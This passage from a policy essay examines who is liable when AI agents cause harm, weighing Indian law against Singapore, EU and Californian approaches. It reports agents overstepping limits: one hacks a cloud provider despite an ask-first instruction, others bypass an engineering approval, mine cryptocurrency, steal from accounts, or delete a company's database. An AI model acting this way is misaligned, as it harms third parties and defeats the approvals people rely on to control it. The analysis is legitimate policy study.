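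To prove its loss, the retailer needs a list of all 10,000 refunds, with evidence that the goods never came back. The total that left its bank account isn't enough, because some of the weekend's refunds were probably correct. The retailer should also record when its staff first noticed the problem, when they stopped the agent and what they did to recover the money. Narayanan, Gupta and Sakarya (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, say the relevant records for cyber incidents include preserved logs, internal breach documents, records of remediation after the incident and evidence of security safeguards. An audit report under the CERT-In guidelines could supply dated evidence of those safeguards.

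The retailer also has to keep records that help the integrator's case, such as an unanswered alert from Saturday morning. If those records go missing after a dispute begins, a court may infer that they would have hurt the retailer's case.

A supplier may hold the records that would prove its own breach. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas describe EU rights to evidence, but these are for injured claimants and don't apply to a retailer suing its integrator in India. An Indian court can order a party to produce documents, but by then the supplier may have deleted them under its normal schedule. The contract should require the supplier to preserve all relevant logs as soon as the retailer reports an incident.

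The contract should also require help with the certificates needed to use logs as evidence. Under section 63 of the Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam, a party that offers a copy of an electronic record in court normally needs a certificate from the person in charge of the computer or the activity, and another from an expert. The certificate includes a *hash value*, a string of characters calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. The retailer can arrange this for its own logs. If it sues the integrator and needs logs from the integrator's servers, it may need one of the integrator's employees to sign.

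## Is existing law enough, or does India need new liability rules?

The retailer in the refund example could bargain for its supplier's logs. Someone with no contract depends on the rights the law provides, so much of the debate over reform concerns whether those rights are adequate. The Indian government and DSCI start from existing law, while a report by a law firm and a paper by the lead writer of the government's own guidelines describe problems with it. The two sides partly agree, because the government also accepts that the law is unclear about who is liable.

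### The case for existing law

The IT ministry published a draft on AI governance in early 2025 and received more than 2,500 submissions, according to Khaitan & Co (2025). A new committee then wrote the AI Governance Guidelines, which the ministry released that November. The committee concluded that India doesn't need a separate AI law "at this stage", because its laws on information technology, data protection, consumer protection and crime can deal with many of the risks.

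One of the committee's reasons was that it wanted regulators to be able to intervene as risks emerge, without committing India to detailed rules for a technology that keeps changing. Another was that it expects wide use of AI to raise productivity and create jobs. One of its seven principles, "Innovation over Restraint", puts responsible innovation ahead of caution when all else is equal. According to the government's Press Information Bureau (2025), the Guidelines therefore create no independent audits, appeals or oversight bodies, and leave enforcement to the regulators of each industry. Mondaq's *MeitY releases India AI Governance Guidelines with deliberate focus on enabling innovation* reports that the IT ministry's secretary, S. Krishnan, similarly said the government would avoid prescriptive regulation for now, consult widely and strengthen existing laws.

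Existing law is also quicker to use than a new Act. A court can hear a negligence claim over an AI agent today. Parliament passed the data protection Act in 2023, but companies won't have to comply with most of it until May 2027.

The committee recommended grading liability by the function a company performs, the level of risk and whether the company observed due diligence. A travel company that tested its booking agent might then face milder consequences than one that didn't. This works well for penalties, which a regulator can reduce for a careful company. It is harder to apply to compensation, because a customer with the wrong ticket has lost ₹18,000 however careful the company was. If due diligence also reduced the compensation, the customer would bear part of that loss.

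The committee did not consider current law complete. The Guidelines list clear liability regimes as a short-term priority, amendments to existing laws as a medium-term one, and new laws for emerging risks as a longer-term one. In a summary of the Guidelines published on 15 February 2026, the government acknowledged "insufficient clarity" about how to attribute liability across developers, deployers and end users. It said the relevant laws urgently needed review, and recommended guidance notes or circulars to explain how they apply to companies in the AI value chain.

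DSCI's guide resembles those guidance notes but lacks the government's authority. It proposes no new standards, which suits DSCI's aim of speeding up adoption. Godse told Business Standard that without clear decision spaces, talk of liability won't lead to "practical, sector-specific action". DSCI can revise a discussion paper after the next serious incident much faster than Parliament can amend an Act, but a discussion paper can't give courts new powers to obtain evidence or change the statutory definition of a product.

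The committee also based its conclusion on "the current assessment of risks", which dates from November 2025. An agent deleted PocketOS's database five months later. By September 2026, Business Standard was reporting that incidents involving agents had renewed the debate over stronger binding oversight. These incidents are a good reason to repeat the assessment, though they don't prove that India needs a new statute.

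### The case for reform

For its February 2026 report on AI liability, the firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas reviewed eight Indian statutes and the law of four other jurisdictions, and found three gaps. Indian statutes don't clearly recognise the different companies in an AI value chain, their definitions of a product and a defect fit AI poorly, and claimants struggle to prove what caused the harm.

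Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas's report gives the example of an AI baby monitor that reacts to a reporter's voice on television and keeps nudging the baby to go into another room. The monitor is plainly unsafe, but it may not be defective under the Consumer Protection Act, because there may be no law or contract requiring the manufacturer to make it ignore the television.

The firm's main proposal is to tie each company's legal responsibility to its influence and control over an AI system. Where nobody can trace the cause of an accident, it suggests looking at control instead, by asking which company was best placed to prevent or reduce the harm. In the PocketOS case, a court could then consider Railway's control over the deletion process and PocketOS's control over the stored token, without having to find out why the model deleted anything.

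That would make some disputes easier to resolve, but when either company could have prevented the whole loss, the court would still have to decide how much weight to give each kind of control. The firm acknowledges that dividing liability among several companies remains unsolved, even in mature legal systems.

The firm objects that SEBI's rule makes a broker responsible for its AI because the investor can see the broker, even if a supplier caused the error. It considers this unfair and likely to discourage innovation. But an investor needs a defendant who is easy to identify, and the broker is much better placed than the investor to pursue the supplier. A control-based rule would be fairer to the broker if it applied only after the investor had been paid.

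The report also probably overstates how often nobody would be liable, because it leaves out tort law, including the right under *Khenyei* to recover full damages from any one of several careless parties. The firm's own examples show that judges can adapt existing law. In *Savita Garg v National Heart Institute* (2004), the Supreme Court required a hospital to show that it had taken proper care of a patient it had admitted. The firm sees this as weakening the link between liability and fault, but a court could use similar reasoning to make a travel company explain what its AI agent did.

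The firm also suggests that India study a *safe harbour* modelled on a Californian bill, SB 813. Independent expert bodies would certify AI systems, and developers of certified systems would have a defence against some civil claims. This could encourage careful testing, but if a certified system failed, injured people would bear the losses unless someone else had to compensate them. The firm also proposes specialist AI benches in existing courts, supported by technical experts, which would not have this drawback.

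*Governing AI Agents*, published by IIT Madras in March 2026, carries particular weight because its author, Amlan Mohanty, led the writing of the government's Guidelines. Writing in a personal capacity, Mohanty calls the allocation of responsibility "the most contested issue" in AI governance and asks policymakers to resolve it urgently. The paper draws on interviews with people at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Reliance Jio and the Indian stockbroker Zerodha.

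Mohanty found that model developers want responsibility to fall close to where the agent acts, usually on the deployer. They say they can't see how customers use their models and that contracts often forbid them from looking. Deployers answer that developers design the guardrails, decide how agents can be used and have more bargaining power. Both accounts can be accurate, but each group has a financial reason to emphasise the facts that favour it.

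Mohanty suggests that each step an agent takes should create a record cryptographically linked to the one before, so that a regulator can trace a failure backwards, but concedes that the idea is at an early stage. Mohanty proposes no particular liability rule, and even with a complete record, a court would still have to decide which company should have prevented the failure.

### Singapore's test of the common law

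Singapore's discussion paper is useful to India because both countries inherited English common law. IMDA convened more than 20 people, who met between March and May 2026. They included academics, practising lawyers and employees of OpenAI, Google, Meta and DBS Bank, all of whom took part as individuals. The membership list includes no consumer organisation, which is a weakness in a study of how the law treats consumers.

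A majority of the group thought the common law could handle many cases with some adaptation. To test this, IMDA's paper describes a user, Alice, who asks her personal assistant agent to book her a place in a popular class when booking opens at midnight. The agent needs her details from a document held by a cloud provider whose service is down for maintenance. Alice has told the agent to ask before doing anything with a high impact. The agent classes hacking the provider as high-impact, but reasons that Alice is asleep and the class may fill up, so it hacks the provider without asking. The attack prolongs the outage and exposes other people's documents, and some of those people become victims of identity theft.

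The victims would have trouble suing in negligence. They have no relationship with the company that sold Alice the agent, and a court may hesitate to hold that the company owes a duty to everyone its agent might affect. The company may have tested the agent properly, Alice took a sensible precaution, and the cloud provider met the industry's security standards. A court might also decide that nobody could have foreseen a booking assistant committing a cyberattack. It is therefore possible that everyone was careful and the victims recover nothing.

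The group then considered strict liability. The model developer, the agent's supplier and the deployer could all be liable, so victims could claim from any of them and the companies would divide the cost afterwards. Alternatively, the law could name one company to pay first, perhaps the one with the most money or the closest connection to the accident.

Some members liked the idea because it would spare victims a technical dispute about fault. Others worried that it might create unlimited liability for a general-purpose product, treat companies that invest in safety the same as those that don't, and make users careless. Some members replied that even a careful company knows agents are unpredictable when it decides to sell one.

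The group discussed narrower versions of strict liability, including applying it only to high-risk uses, only to dealings with consumers, or only up to a fixed amount. It also considered limiting liability to people one or two steps removed from the agent. But the paper makes no policy recommendations, so it isn't evidence that Singapore has chosen either approach.

### The EU's product liability directive

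The EU has already revised its Product Liability Directive. The new version, adopted in 2024, covers products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law. It expressly makes software a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it online, so it avoids the doubt under India's consumer law about whether an AI agent is a "product".

The directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products even without proof that they were careless. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's ability to learn after its release. Under this test, the baby monitor would probably be defective, even if no contract mentioned television.

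#### Substantial modification

A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as a manufacturer. Product safety rules may specify which changes are substantial. Otherwise, a change is substantial if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee in its risk assessment, and also creates or increases a hazard.

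If an integrator fine-tunes a document-summarising model to order meals for people with allergies, that would probably qualify as a substantial modification. Training the same model to greet users in Marathi would not, because it creates no new danger. The directive also gives the modifier a defence if the defect lies in a part of the product that the modification didn't affect.

Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. But a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for the product as a whole.

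#### Disclosure and presumptions

The claimant still has to prove that the product was defective, that there was damage, and that the defect caused it, but the directive makes this easier. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

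The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas give the example of a delivery drone that suddenly falls from the sky. If the claimant establishes a defect and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.

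Another presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant may then need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by producing logs that prove its agent ordered the correct meal and the airline's kitchen added the nuts.

The directive applies to software, but covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and data loss, not purely financial loss. It also excludes property used only for professional purposes, and any data used for professional purposes. An EU customer with a ticket for the wrong month, or a business in PocketOS's position, would therefore need another kind of claim.

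The EU also abandoned a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have introduced presumptions in claims based on fault. National courts still decide these claims mainly under national law. India would go further than the EU if it applied similar presumptions to every negligence claim involving an agent. Indian companies that sell agents in Europe will have to deal with the EU's Product Liability Directive whatever India decides.

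### California's AB 316

California has taken a much smaller step. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't defend themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The statute doesn't make defendants automatically liable. They can still argue that their conduct didn't cause the loss, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another company was more at fault. In a California lawsuit over an incident like PocketOS's, the maker of the coding agent couldn't avoid liability by arguing that the agent acted on its own, but it could still argue that the customer's stored token and the cloud provider's deletion process contributed to the loss.

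The reform costs little because it creates no regulator, certificate or compensation fund. It would probably change little in India, where software isn't a legal person and companies can't easily present it as an independent wrongdoer. A similar provision would spare claimants from having to rebut an argument like the one Air Canada made in *Moffatt*, but it wouldn't help them get logs or identify the supplier at fault.

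The European and Californian rules would affect the running examples differently:

| Harm | EU directive | AB 316 |
|---|---|---|
| A traveller loses ₹18,000 on a ticket for the wrong month | No claim, because the loss is purely financial | The travel company can't blame the agent's autonomy |
| An agent orders a meal containing nuts and a traveller falls ill | A claim against the agent's manufacturer if the agent was defective, with help in proving it | The traveller must still prove the claim under ordinary law |
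| A coding agent deletes a company's live database | No claim for data used for professional purposes | The companies involved can still dispute causation and blame each other |

### Who should bear losses nobody could foresee?

The disagreement about unforeseeable losses matters most to people who have no contract to rely on, such as the victims of Alice's agent. The Pune company's customer can rely on the company's promise of a seat.

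Reported incidents suggest that wholly unforeseeable harm is still rare. IMDA's group heard about an agent that needed approval to release a software fix from a company's head of engineering, who was off work in another timezone. The agent bypassed the approval. The paper also mentions an agent that diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. The agents' methods were surprising, but unauthorised changes and wasted computing power are familiar problems.

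Existing law can deal with many such surprises, because it usually requires only the type of harm to be foreseeable. The paper's example is a trading agent that steals from other users' accounts. The company running it may never have imagined theft, but it knew that a trading agent could lose people money. It is less clear whether the type of harm was foreseeable when a booking assistant causes identity theft, and more capable agents may produce more such cases.

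For such cases, there is a good argument for making a company that profits from the agent bear the loss. It chose to supply or use the agent, and can limit the agent's powers, buy insurance and include the cost in its prices. A stranger whose documents the agent exposed could do none of this. The argument against is that liability can't encourage a precaution nobody knew to take. But it may discourage a company from giving an agent more freedom than the job requires.

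Strict liability doesn't always solve the problem either. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer ordinarily has a defence if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. A manufacturer that knew its agents sometimes ignored instructions would have trouble using that defence, but one whose agent failed in a completely new way might succeed. An Indian law meant to compensate every victim would have to remove the defence or fund the compensation another way.

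### Who should have to prove the cause?

Indian claimants normally have to prove causation, and Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas want courts to give them more help. Some members of Singapore's group thought ordinary law could cope, since claimants have always had difficulty proving complicated cases. Others believed that cases involving AI agents were much harder to prove because the companies hold far more of the information than claimants do.

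ThePrint noted that India has had no AI-related consumer cases, but this is poor evidence of whether existing law works. Problems of proof may have kept people from suing, but so might low awareness, small losses or quick refunds.

The PocketOS incident is more informative. If Crane and Railway had stayed silent, a car rental firm would have known only that its bookings had disappeared. It could have asked a court for documents, but it would first have had to decide which companies to sue and explain what they might have done wrong.

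The case for new legislation is strongest on access to evidence. A narrow rule could require companies to preserve an agent's logs after a serious incident and disclose the relevant parts to an injured person with a plausible claim. If a company destroyed or withheld the logs, the court would presume the fact that they were likely to prove. Indian courts can already draw such inferences, but a statute would make the result more predictable and specify which records companies must keep.

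Logs contain personal data and trade secrets, so a judge might need to restrict who can read them. A presumption should apply against the company that controls the missing evidence. The Pune company shouldn't lose a case because a model provider refused to disclose its test results, unless the Pune company could have obtained them. In its paper, IMDA warns that even logs that include an agent's written reasoning may not explain its action.

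A broader presumption, applied even when a company has disclosed everything, would help more victims but would also make some companies pay for harm they didn't cause. It is easier to justify when an agent has injured someone than when two businesses are arguing over lost profits, because the businesses could have required logs in their contracts.

### Could small firms carry strict liability?

Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas warn that rigid liability rules could discourage small developers and startups. Their report has no figures on how many Indian firms would leave the market or how much insurance would cost them.

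The firm does cite a 2018 study by the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo of American companies that supplied polymers for medical implants. After these suppliers' liability risk rose sharply, innovation in implants fell substantially, although innovation in the polymers did not change significantly. Liability for a supplier can therefore harm companies further down the supply chain. For instance, if a model provider withdrew from medical uses, small Indian health startups could lose a product they depend on.

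But the study doesn't show that strict liability would be too much for small AI firms. It concerned suppliers of a physical material, in a legal system known for expensive lawsuits. It also measured innovation without weighing the loss against the benefits of compensation or safer products. The study is most relevant to AI suppliers with little control over the final use of their products, which is a reason to be careful about making model providers liable for every agent built on their models.

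India already imposes no-fault liability on people with little money. Under the Motor Vehicles Act, the family of someone killed in a road accident can claim a fixed sum without proving that the driver was careless. A scooter owner can bear this liability because insurance is compulsory and the amount is limited.

A similar arrangement might work for some AI agents. Suppose each of 1,000 small firms has a 1 in 500 chance each year of causing a loss of ₹1 crore. One claim could bankrupt a firm, but the average cost is ₹20,000 per firm per year. An insurer could charge each firm that amount plus a margin for its costs and profit, and pay the two claims it expects in a typical year.

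The calculation works only if accidents are largely independent. Scooter crashes are, but hundreds of firms may use the same model, and one bad update could make all their agents fail together. If the update caused losses at 300 of the 1,000 firms, the insurer would face claims of ₹300 crore after collecting little more than ₹2 crore in premiums that year. It would need reinsurance, a limit on its total payments or an exclusion for failures of a shared model, though an exclusion would leave the small firms uninsured against the event most likely to ruin them all.

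The law can also protect small firms without reducing what the victim receives. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer that uses a small software maker's component can agree not to seek reimbursement from that maker if the component is defective. The injured person can still sue either company. Indian law could offer the same protection to a startup that supplies a tool to a large product company, although the startup would need enough bargaining power to get the agreement.

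For now, strict liability for every loss an agent causes would be hard to price. A capped scheme for physical injuries, backed by compulsory insurance, would be more practical. Even that would need reliable figures on how often agents cause harm and how much the harm costs. The government's planned national database of AI incidents could provide some of these figures, especially if companies had to report the size of the loss and which model was involved.
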